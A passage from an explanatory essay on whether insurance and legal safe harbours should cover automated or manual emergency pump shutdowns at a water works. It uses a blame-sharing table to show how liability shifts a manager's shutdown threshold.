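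Ordinary cyber insurance may not cover both cases. Some policies pay for a voluntary shutdown during an attack, but an insurer might refuse to pay for a shutdown after a false alarm because there was no attack. The water works should settle this with its insurer before it authorises software to stop the pump.

### Should the law protect operators who follow the rules?

A legal safe harbour would protect those who meet conditions like these from lawsuits or penalties. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A company that follows a recognised security framework has a defence against certain claims that poor security caused the breach. The law doesn't cover a plant's decision to stop its process.

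The case for extending the idea is that fear of blame can distort decisions. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a stop at the water works was worthwhile if the chance of a real attack was above 1.25 per cent. Suppose the plant manager would take all the blame for a wrong stop but only a tenth of the blame for a late one, because the committee shares it. A manager who considered only their own blame would wait until the chance reached 12.5 per cent.

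| Share of the blame that the manager expects to bear | Chance of an attack at which the manager would stop the pump |
|---|---|
| All of it for a wrong stop and for a late one | 1.25% |
| All of it for a wrong stop, a tenth for a late one | 12.5% |
| A tenth for a wrong stop, all of it for a late one | 0.125% |
| A tenth for either | 1.25% |

A safe harbour for automatic stops alone could move a manager from the second row to the third, where the pump would stop far too easily, so the legal protection might excuse careless automation. Protecting both decisions equally restores the right threshold, but it also gives the manager less reason to spend money on better alarms and faster approval, because either kind of mistake would do the manager less harm.

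There is little evidence that fear of legal liability causes delay in plants. Colonial's supervisor ordered a shutdown promptly without any special immunity. The committee in the illustrative example spent most of its 44 minutes finding people and settling who could decide, which a safe harbour would not change.

A better option is a narrower protection that shields the operator and the plant manager from discipline and personal lawsuits if they followed a tested procedure in good faith, whether that meant stopping the pump or checking first. The water works would still have to compensate customers, and could recover the money from a vendor or contractor that had caused the loss. This would reduce the pressure on the people who have to decide at three in the morning, and leave the cost with the organisations that can afford better tests and more staff. The protection should depend on results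 as well as paperwork, including a measured false-alarm rate, a restart that staff completed before the tanks would have run dry, and drills in which approval came before the harm would have occurred.
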